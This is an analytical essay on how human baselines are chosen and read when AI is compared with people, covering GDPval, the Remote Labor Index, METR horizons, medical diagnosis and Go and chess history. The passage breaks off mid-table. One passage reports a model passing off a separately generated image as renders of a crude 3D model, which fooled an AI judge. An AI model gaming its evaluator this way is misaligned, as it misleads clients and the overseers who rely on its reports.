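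An extreme example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, every expert has a 65% chance of answering any one correctly, and every non-expert has a 34% chance. Two experts and three non-experts check each question, and the designers select questions by Diamond's rule:

| | All questions | Selected questions, original checkers | Selected questions, new people |
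|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| Non-experts | 34% | 20% | 34% |

In this example, the selected questions differ from the rest only in that the experts were lucky on them and the non-experts unlucky. The gap between the two groups still grows from 31 points to 80, and the non-experts appear to do worse than random guessing. Real questions differ in difficulty, so Diamond presumably does contain more questions that experts can answer and others can't. New experts would then score somewhere between 65% and 100%, and finding out where would require testing them.

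Using the 65% from the full set as the expert benchmark for Diamond is also wrong, because that figure includes questions that Diamond leaves out. A model that scores 80% on Diamond beats the 65% but might not beat a new group of experts on the same 198 questions. The error matters less for current models, which score well above 80%.

The label "non-expert" is misleading here too, because the people who scored 34% were highly skilled and had plenty of time to search. Members of the general population might do little better than guess.

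### Average, best and pooled teams

In the FrontierMath contest at MIT, o4-mini beat the average team but not the best team or the eight teams combined. Epoch AI reports that individual teams solved between 13% and 26% of the 23 questions, or three to six questions each. o4-mini solved five, each of which was also solved by at least one team.

Combining people's answers made less difference in the MIT contest than in the ARC-AGI-1 study, where it raised the human score from 64% to 99% because nearly every puzzle could be solved by someone in a group of ten. In the MIT contest, 15 of the 23 questions went unsolved, so combining answers could not help with those. On the eight questions that needed only undergraduate knowledge, o4-mini and the average team both solved about half, and the combined teams solved three-quarters.

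The contest's rules may also have lowered the human score. Teams earned two points for an advanced question and one for a general question, plus an extra point for each subject in which they answered at least one question correctly. A team trying to win had reason to spend an hour on one hard question rather than answer two easier ones, but the comparison with o4-mini counted every question equally.

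Epoch AI put the most informative human baseline for the full FrontierMath set at 30% to 50%. A range seems right, since a contest with eight teams provides too little data to justify the precision of a single figure.

### What testers report about the people

Readers can seldom check a human baseline as closely as these. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of how well AI systems understand images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 47 of those included a score. One report stated a time limit for the people who took the test, and one gave the resolution of their screen. On a test of small visual details, a person with a poor screen may fail a question they could easily answer on a better one.

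*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires testers to describe the participants and report any differences between the test the people took and the test the machine took. If testers have no human baseline, they must explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or impractical, offer another reference point, and describe how they obtained any expert judgments used for it.

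If OpenAI had had to name the group behind its bar exam percentile, the problem with that figure would have been obvious immediately. To work out what a typical person scores on ARC-AGI-3, readers need more than a description of the group. They also need individual results, including those of people who failed. ARC Prize published these for its public games, so anyone who disagrees with its choice of the median finisher can calculate a different benchmark.

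## Comparing AI with working professionals

Most paid work has no answer key, so to compare AI with working professionals, researchers have to recruit professionals, collect work from them and ask other people to judge it against the machine's. In October 2025 one such comparison put the best AI model almost level with the professionals, and another found that the best AI agent failed 39 projects out of 40.

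### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares AI models with professionals at producing workplace documents, spreadsheets and presentations. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These are the occupations in each sector that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work.

GDPval recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14. They also needed a record of recognition, promotion and management, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each wrote requests based on their own past work and supplied the finished product, or deliverable. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

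For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from people and models, spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI has since reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ran newer models on GDPval tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. These turn counts don't show how either model compares with a professional.

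The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### What a 50% win rate means

A score of 50% on GDPval would mean that a model is as good as the median accountant if the human work came from a random sample of accountants, no comparison ended in a tie and the model was equally good at every kind of task.

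GDPval's experts were a selected group. If their work is one standard deviation better than their profession's average, a model that beats them half the time is at about the 84th percentile of the profession. Nobody has measured the real gap. The experts' 14 years of experience are weak evidence of a large gap, since experience hardly predicts performance, but the promotions and the quiz probably selected more strongly. The experts also had an advantage because they wrote the requests themselves. An equally skilled colleague who saw only the request might lose to them more than half the time.

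GDPval's headline figure counts ties as successes, which distorts the score in the other direction. If two equally good accountants tied on 20% of tasks and split the rest evenly, each would score 60% against the other. A model that scored 50% with the same share of ties would have lost more comparisons than it won.

An average can also hide uneven capability. A model that always won in 22 occupations and always lost in the other 22 would score 50% without resembling the median worker in any of the 44.

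Even when the humans are a random sample of workers, a model's win rate differs from its percentile unless the model is at the median, because the quality of both human and model work varies from task to task. Suppose workers' average quality has an SD of 1, and each piece of work, human or model, varies around its maker's average with an SD of 1 as well. The difference in quality between a model's piece and a random worker's piece then has an SD of √3, or 1.73. A model 1 SD above the average worker is better than 84% of workers but wins only 72% of comparisons, and one at the 99th percentile wins 91%.

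Disagreement between graders also pulls scores towards 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons. If graders had only two options and were all equally accurate, 71% agreement would mean each picked the better piece about 82% of the time. A model would then score 82% if its work was slightly better than the expert's on every task, and 18% if it was always slightly worse. GPT-5.4's 83% could therefore reflect a bigger lead over the experts than it seems to, or a smaller one if many of its successes were ties.

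GDPval also mixes two reference groups when it prices a task. It multiplies the hours that experts say the task takes by the median wage in the occupation. Experts probably work faster than the median worker and earn more per hour, so the price combines an expert's speed with an ordinary worker's pay.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used projects that freelancers had already done for money. They recruited 358 people through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. On average, these people had completed 89 jobs there, worked 2,341 hours and earned $23,364. They sold the researchers samples of their past work, each with the brief, the input files and the finished product. After adding a few projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, the researchers had 240, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, product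 designs and video games. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Three evaluators judged by majority vote whether each AI deliverable met the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Most of those six were cheap. Together they were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so Manus completed only 1.2% of the work by value.

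Many failures were obvious. Across the agents, 36% of deliverables were incomplete, such as an eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, and 18% included corrupted files.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would also agree 94% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the judging now that machines pass more often, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as AI work gets more complex.

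Scores have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the early rise may come from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would.

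It also tested an AI judge in place of the human evaluators. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators. One project shows how a judge could be fooled. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured model and produced the attractive picture separately with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice, but AI judges are still poor at operating that kind of software.

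Even Fable 5.2's 41.3% has no human score for comparison. The freelancer's work is the standard, so it passes by definition, much as people score 100% on ARC-AGI-2. A second freelancer given the same brief would surely fail sometimes, perhaps often on design work, where clients differ in taste. If other freelancers passed on 60% of projects, 41.3% would look much closer to human performance than it does against an implied 100%. Paying a second freelancer to do even 50 of the projects would provide the missing human score.

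### Why the two tests disagree

The two tests came out in the same month with very different results:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of the humans | 14 years in the occupation | 2,341 hours on Upwork |
| Average time per task | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Do judges know which work is human? | Not officially | Yes |
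| Best AI result, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The Upwork freelancers' skill doesn't easily explain why the machines did far worse against them than against GDPval's experts. The experts look like the stronger group, since the freelancers' time on Upwork comes to little more than a year of full-time work, although many had presumably worked elsewhere too.

Project length is a more plausible cause, but the Center for AI Safety found that AI success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects take humans longer. Knowing which work came from a machine may have made the evaluators harsher, but it is very unlikely to explain their reports of corrupted files.

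The kind of work is probably the main reason that results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GDPval covers activities that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. The few Remote Labor Index projects that agents completed in 2025 were similar, or involved making simple images and sounds. Agents failed when they had to look at a drawing, or play a game, and notice what was wrong with it. GDPval is therefore more relevant to an employer who wants a market report, and the Remote Labor Index to one who wants a product design.

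In both tests, a professional has already gathered and written down everything the worker needs, which is much of the work in many jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed some of that help in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to find the context themselves. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on the marking scheme.

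Work that scores 65% can still be unusable, as when a report has accurate data and clear charts but reaches the wrong conclusion. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six newer models against the standard it expects of employees, and none met it. The tasks came from one small research organisation, which also judged the results, so they are weak evidence about other workplaces. But this test is closer than either of the larger ones to how an employer would compare a model with an existing employee.

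### METR's task times

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long its tasks take people. Its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* relies on skilled contractors with backgrounds in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They attempted most of the longer tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

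chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take these contractors three hours, though the model may finish them in ten minutes.

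METR leaves out the people who failed, which makes tasks look shorter. If three contractors finish a task in two, three and four hours and two others give up after eight, METR records about 2.9 hours. ARC-AGI-3's median also includes only the people who succeeded.

Contractors start without knowing the code they are hired to work on. METR tested how much this matters by giving contractors some tasks that its staff had already completed on its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

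Take a single invented task, a fault in a company's billing program that a contractor needs three hours to fix. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on faults like this one:

| Who supplies the task time | Time for the fix | The model's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor new to the code | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Maintainer, 5 times as fast | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Maintainer, 18 times as fast | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

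The model is equally good in every row. If maintainers are faster by the same factor on all tasks, using their times as the benchmark lowers every model's horizon but leaves the rate of growth unchanged. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated for the six years to early 2025, models would reach a given horizon 16 to 29 months later when measured by maintainers' times. If horizons double every four months, the delay is 9 to 17 months.

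A contractor is a fairer benchmark for skill than a maintainer, because the contractor and the model are both new to the code. A company choosing between the model and a contractor should also use the time a contractor takes as its benchmark, but a company that already employs a maintainer should use the time the maintainer takes.

Time horizons also rest on the assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for machines. The Center for AI Safety found that this assumption fails for freelance work in general. Models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A horizon measured on software is weak evidence of how a model would do in an architect's office.

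### Work that is just good enough

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts the group's research with METR's finding that models can go from almost never to almost always succeeding at a task within a few years. If that happened across the economy, workers might get little warning.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* tested AI on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations, and people who do those jobs rated the work. The ratings showed steady improvement across many tasks at once instead of sudden jumps. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

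The MIT study counted work as a success if it was of "minimally sufficient" quality, a much lower standard than GDPval's, which is whether the work is as good as a particular expert's. Like Nilsson's employment test, the study sets its benchmark near the weakest worker whose output an employer would still accept. This standard is suitable for judging whether a firm could stop paying for routine reports, but not for a law firm whose clients pay for excellent drafting. The 65% figure does not mean that AI matches 65% of workers.

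### Doctors on hard and typical cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* gives the results:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
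| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the hard cases. In an earlier 2025 version of the study, physicians could not, and they got 20% right. The doctors and cases may have differed between the two versions, so the references may not account for the whole improvement.

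Medical journals publish cases like these because they puzzled doctors, so using them to compare doctors with a machine probably exaggerates the machine's lead. On the more typical cases, that lead shrank from 47 points to 33. It was still large, which matters more because most patients are more like the typical cases.

A generalist would usually refer the hard cases to a specialist, so specialists might be the fairer comparison for them, depending on how the testers assign the cases. Suppose the cases divide evenly between five specialties, and a specialist diagnoses 70% of cases in her own field and 30% in the others. The average score is 70% if every case goes to the right specialist, but only 38% if each specialist attempts every case, which is hardly better than the generalists' 36%.

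The second figure describes a composite human, which a hospital can assemble, but only if somebody first chooses the right specialist. With a puzzling illness, that choice can be a large part of the diagnosis. The best test would let a generalist refer patients to specialists, and would count the cost and delay of each referral. Until someone runs that test, the study supports the claim that MAI-DxO is better on simulated cases than a generalist working alone, but doesn't show that it is better than a good hospital.

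Where there are no specialists, the generalist is the right benchmark even for the rarest diseases. The generalist is also the natural benchmark for typical emergency cases, which generalists handle every day. Their 47% may understate how well they do at work, where they can examine the patient, call a colleague or wait to see what happens overnight. They can also often treat a patient safely before they know exactly what is wrong.

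### The best expert on each task

Most of these studies compare machines with one professional or the average of several, but *TasteVal*, the October 2026 test of research judgement, uses the best human attempt at each task. Its experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They made 24 attempts at eight tasks, an average of three per task.

The main score is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. The result used is the final one from whichever side did worse. If three experts need 20, 30 and 40 hours of computing to reach the same result and a model needs 15, the model's multiplier is 1.3 against the fastest expert, 2 against the middle one and 2.7 against the slowest.

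If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or at roughly the 80th percentile. Choosing the best attempt separately for each task also makes the benchmark a composite of different experts, since the expert who is best at selecting training data may not be the best at fine-tuning a model.

The models got no such help. Each model's score on a task is the average of six attempts. Compared with the best experts, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had multipliers of 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the best experts. All three models would presumably have higher multipliers if compared with the average expert.

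Despite the multiplier of 2.30, Opus 5.5 was only 14% ahead of the best experts in the quality of the final result when computing time is ignored. The experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs before trusting a small gain, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The tasks also suit machines because each one provides a score that shows whether an experiment has worked. On four tasks, the testers hid the scoring from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison could still see their scores. Research in a laboratory seldom comes with a clean score, so the result with the scoring hidden seems a better guide to the job than the main result.

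An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, and one by an expert cost $9,123. A laboratory could therefore buy 32 attempts by the model for the price of one by an expert.

### Professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI with a team of ten professional forecasters selected for their strong records of predicting events. These forecasters are close to being exceptional performers. Combining their forecasts cancels out some individual errors, so the team usually does better than most of its members would alone. This benchmark is therefore far above the average person who makes predictions, and probably above the average professional forecaster.

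*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, reports on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

Metaculus normally scores such contests by taking the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides' probabilities for the actual outcome and multiplying it by 100. On that scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead is equivalent to 50.13% instead of 50%.

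Both sides were teams, so the tie doesn't show that any single bot equals the human team. But an organisation can't easily hire ten of the world's best forecasters for every question, whereas it can run ten bots. If its alternative is one analyst with an ordinary record, the bots could forecast much better than that analyst, even though they only tied with the human team in the test.

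## How quickly machines pass from typical to exceptional human performance

The choice between typical and exceptional people as the benchmark matters much to a forecast only if machines take a long time to get from one level to the other. Suppose a machine will match the median translator in 2030. If it matches the best translator alive six months later, a forecaster who confuses the two benchmarks is wrong by six months, well within the error of any such forecast. If it takes another 30 years, a gifted translator who starts work in 2030 could spend most of a career doing work that machines can't.

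### From the "village idiot" to Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) that the range of human intelligence is tiny. People tend to picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein because they deal only with other humans. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a large empty space to the right. He reasoned that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, and differ at most by some minor genetic changes, while a chimpanzee's brain is far less like either of theirs. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

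The essay is about the distance between brain designs and gives no dates. Scott Alexander explained what it could mean for forecasts in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein on January 2.

That forecast also requires that a small difference in design take little engineering to produce. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives a good reason to doubt this. Harmful mutations enter the human genome in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if brains were very hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but adding a random part rarely makes it better. Similar designs can also perform very differently. The fastest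 runners have nearly the same bodies as mediocre ones but cover a mile about four times as fast.

### Decades for chess, three years for photographs

AI Impacts also looked up how long machines had taken to cross the human range in practice:

| Task | Machines match beginners | Machines match the best people | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
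| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| Recognising photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

A fifth case, the video game StarCraft, took about 20 years from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) compares programs with human players by Elo rating. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the 2,882 that was the highest rating any person had achieved by 2020. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player. The date when programs reached beginner level, roughly 800 points, is less certain. It comes from an unsourced graph that gives a 1957 program about that rating, and another unsourced graph puts a machine above 1,000 around 1950.

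Those 49 years start from a beginner, which is rarely the benchmark anyone cares about. If the machines' ratings rose steadily over the period, they gained about 43 points a year, and the time left to overtake the best player depended heavily on the starting group:

| Starting benchmark | Elo rating | Years to overtake the best player |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 49 |
| Average tournament player | 1,500 | 33 |
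| Professional level | 2,200 | 16 |
| Grandmaster | 2,500 | 9 |

The pace of progress didn't change much after machines passed the human range. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006.

In draughts, the date when machines reached the top of the human range depends on what counts as matching the best player. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat him in a completed match. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no machine could meet a standard that required beating a flawless player.

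*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player. Alexander points out that much of the progress came at the end. As late as September 2015, no program was known to have beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one. The crossing can therefore be said to have taken more than 30 years if the human range starts with beginners, or six months if it starts with professionals.

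The human range for labelling photographs was narrow because nobody had trained for long, so this case is less of an exception than it looks. The test allows five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) takes its lower benchmark from five untrained people, including friends of the researchers, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. Its upper benchmark is one person who had practised on a few hundred images and got 94.9%. The best program got 72% in 2010, 85% in 2012 and 95.5% in 2015. Nobody has spent 20 years competing at labelling photographs, as a grandmaster might have at chess, so the upper benchmark is closer to a keen beginner than to an exceptional performer.

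AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its slow cases are board games. These cases also come from decades when computers were far weaker, and the time machines take to cross the human range depends on how fast they are improving as well as on how widely people differ. Some recent crossings have been much faster. The best models scored near zero on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in March 2026, but by September, with a favourable setup, they beat the median human finisher on almost every level.

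Yudkowsky has since written that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. One possible defence of his original view is that language models begin by imitating human writing, which quickly brings them to roughly ordinary ability, but may then slow down because the internet contains much less writing by geniuses. If so, a system that learned in another way might cross the range much faster. However, METR's measurements of software tasks show no such slowdown, which weakens this defence.

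### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander found both the argument from brains and the record from games persuasive. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but he still found it strange that machines should take decades to get from the level of an average person to Einstein's, when the gap between a mouse and an average person looks far larger.

Perhaps games give a misleading picture because brains did not evolve to play them. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 computer to run only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations a second. A weak chess player may be using a powerful brain in a similarly roundabout way, and a champion may have found a more direct one, so small differences between brains could produce huge differences in chess skill.

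This explanation should not apply to driving, which relies on recognising objects and moving around them, as our ancestors had to. Yet in 2017 Alexander thought self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for a while at a skill level between the worst human drivers and the best.

The cars may have been far better than people at judging distances but far worse at coping with ice or animals on the road, which put their overall performance somewhere in the middle. Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that machines with such mixed abilities fell within the human range so often. One of his readers gave the good answer that people compare humans with machines only at tasks where both have a chance, and so don't hold contests in, for example, compiling spreadsheets.

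Alexander finally suggests that the human range really is enormous. He invents a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI gained 4 points a year, it would reach the chimpanzee's level after 5 years, the average person's after 25 and Einstein's after 50. Most of the progress would take place within the human range, as it did in chess.

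No existing measurement can settle whether such a scale is right. One rough measure compares an animal's brain size with its body size, and gives about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Forecasters who use the gap between median and top researchers as a unit must also choose between ratios and differences.

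Even a wide human range would not be entirely reassuring. Alexander notes that evolution got from apes to humans quickly, so if the distance between them is vast, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists.

### If everyone had trained

The range of human skill at Go is wide mostly because it includes people who have never played. A commenter on *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models*, a 2021 post about the cost of running large AI systems, argued that the range would be much smaller if we compared people after extensive training. The commenter guessed that a median person could then reach a few amateur dan, the ranks above the beginner and intermediate grades.

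Go players measure gaps in skill by handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Amateur ranks are about one stone apart, so a 7-dan amateur is about 36 stones better than a 30-kyu beginner. One commenter put the gap between an unusually bad player and the best one at perhaps 10 stones if both had trained fully. At a steady pace, machines that took a little over 30 years to cover the 36-stone range would cross those 10 stones in eight or nine years.

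The commenter also guessed that, for programs like AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, doubling the size of the model improves play by about one stone. Improving by ten stones would then take ten doublings, or a model about 1,000 times as large. That would take ten years if developers doubled the size every year, or ten months if they doubled it every month. On this view, Go programs quickly passed the professionals mainly because a company suddenly put far more resources into the problem. The commenter expected this to be harder to repeat with general AI, since companies would already be spending heavily by the time it matched an average person.

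The narrower range, among trained people, is the relevant one for replacing workers. But the figure of 10 stones is a guess that nobody has tested by training a random sample of adults in Go. Chess ratings suggest that the trained range can still be wide. Chess machines took about 16 years to get from professional level to the top, even though all the human players in that range had practised for years. In complex jobs, too, the best worker in a hundred produces two to three times as much as the median one.

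"Exceptional" performance covers a wide range. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* measures it in standard deviations (SD) within a field of two million people. If ability follows a bell curve, the best person in such a field is about 5 SD above the median, while the top 1% begins at 2.3 SD. A machine that gained one SD a year would take 2.3 years to get from the median to the top 1%, and another 2.7 to match the best person. Bell curves are unreliable so far from the middle, but a forecast of "exceptional performance" should specify whether the benchmark is the top 1% or the best person.

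### A scale based on the world's population

To measure how fast a machine is crossing the human range in general, researchers need a scale that works across tasks. One candidate, from Romero and colleagues, defines a question's level as −log₁₀ of the share of the world's people who could answer it. A question that half of them could answer is at level 0.3, one that 1% could answer is at level 2, and one that only one person in the world's eight billion could answer is at level 9.9. (A second version of the formula in the same paper adds 0.5 to each level.) On this scale, the bottom of the top 1% is 1.7 levels above the typical person, and the best person alive is nearly 8 levels above that.

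Because the levels depend on rarity, a machine can reach a high one by learning something that few people have studied. If 3% of the world's people can read a simple Portuguese menu, translating one is at level 1.5, so a machine that learned Portuguese would seem to have made a lot of progress towards exceptional performance. The commenter on Go would object that most of this progress came from other people's lack of training. The world's population also includes babies and people with dementia, which, as Romero and colleagues acknowledge, makes the human level easier for a machine to reach.

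The shares are language models' estimates. For example, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international school test correctly answered a question about walking speed. A model had to adjust that figure to estimate the share for the whole world, allowing for differences in schooling, age and health, and for how much people forget.

The checks on this method covered an easier problem, in which the models estimated a whole group's results from those of a smaller group within it. The question therefore already contained part of the answer. No true figure exists for the whole world, and the models disagreed about it. On questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the pupils' results by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. If 60% of pupils answered a question correctly,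 one model might put the world figure at 51% and another at 16%, which would place the same question at level 0.3 or level 0.8.

Culture also made a large difference. In one group of countries, including the United States, England and Australia, the models' estimates of question difficulty correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In another group, including Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates were useless for ranking questions there.

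The scale is least reliable near the top, where it measures exceptional performance. An error of three percentage points in the estimated share of people who can answer a question hardly matters when half the world can answer it, but it can turn a true 1% into 4% and lower the level from 2 to 1.4. School tests and short reasoning quizzes also can't distinguish a problem that one person in ten thousand could solve from one that only one in a million could.

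Romero and colleagues also compared their levels with an existing set of difficulty ratings for 18 kinds of demand. Raising the rating by one step divided the estimated share of people who could succeed by 32 for task length, by 5 for required knowledge and by only 1.3 for spatial reasoning. A machine that improves by two steps on the existing ratings may therefore overtake nearly everybody in one ability and relatively few people in another.

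### Average humans, experts and champions on one ladder

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind devised a way to rank AI models and tests together, even when no model has taken all the tests. A model rates highly if it does well on tests that are hard for other models, and a test rates as hard if capable models do badly on it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used published human scores to add groups of people to the data as though they were models.

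| Group | Capability | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet, in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast: October 2027 |

A skilled generalist here is typically someone with a degree or doctorate in another field. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had a capability of 2.81. The Lab extended the leading models' trend in a straight line to get its forecast of October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

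On this scale, the gap between average humans and domain experts is 1.99 points, the same as the gap between domain experts and top performers. Models would take about five years to cross the whole range, from late 2022 to late 2027, which is far longer than the single day Alexander imagined but a tenth of the time machines needed in chess. Choosing domain experts instead of average humans as the benchmark changes the date by about three years, which matters, but less than it would have in 1957.

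For most groups, these numbers rest on only two to four human scores. The top performers' position depends on the best player of a geography game and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who each scored 90%. One of the three scores for average humans is the crowd workers' result on MMLU, and the experts' scores include the MMLU figure that Hendrycks and colleagues partly guessed. One of the two figures for expert committees is the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, which isn't a test score. A different gold medallist or a different game might move the forecast by a year or more.

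One reader objected that models clearly had not passed the average human in late 2022, because average humans still had jobs. The Lab replied that passing domain experts means only that a model is at least as accurate on these closed-ended tests.

### When average humans outrank experts

The ladder's neat order also depends on the Lab's decision to remove 8 of the 38 tests, mainly common-sense tests and visual puzzles. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

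This happened because average humans had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and have been hard for AI, such as a visual puzzle test on which three volunteers got everything right, while experts had mostly taken science exams. This difference distorts the calculation. Suppose, for example, that a typical model scores 30% on a common-sense test and 70% on a science exam, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(D − C)), where C is the test-taker's capability and D is the test's difficulty. If the model's capability is set at 0, the common-sense test has a difficulty of 0.85 and the science exam −0.85.

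| Group | Test taken | Score | Implied capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average humans | Common sense | 85% | 2.6 |
| Experts | Science exam | 80% | 0.5 |

Average humans seem far more capable because they did well on the common-sense test, which the machine failed. The experts would presumably have done at least as well on that test, and the average humans would have failed the science exam, but nobody gave them those tests. When the Lab filled some of these gaps with its own estimates, most expert groups moved back above average humans, who were still rated too high.

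Testing everyone on every task would rank people correctly, but it wouldn't give machines a single place in that ranking. A person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost always answer a simple question about where a ball will land. We can be much less sure that a model that solves the chemistry problem will also answer the simple question.

In late August 2026 the Lab therefore replaced its single scale with four:

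| Ability | Example of a test | People that leading models had reached |
|---|---|---|
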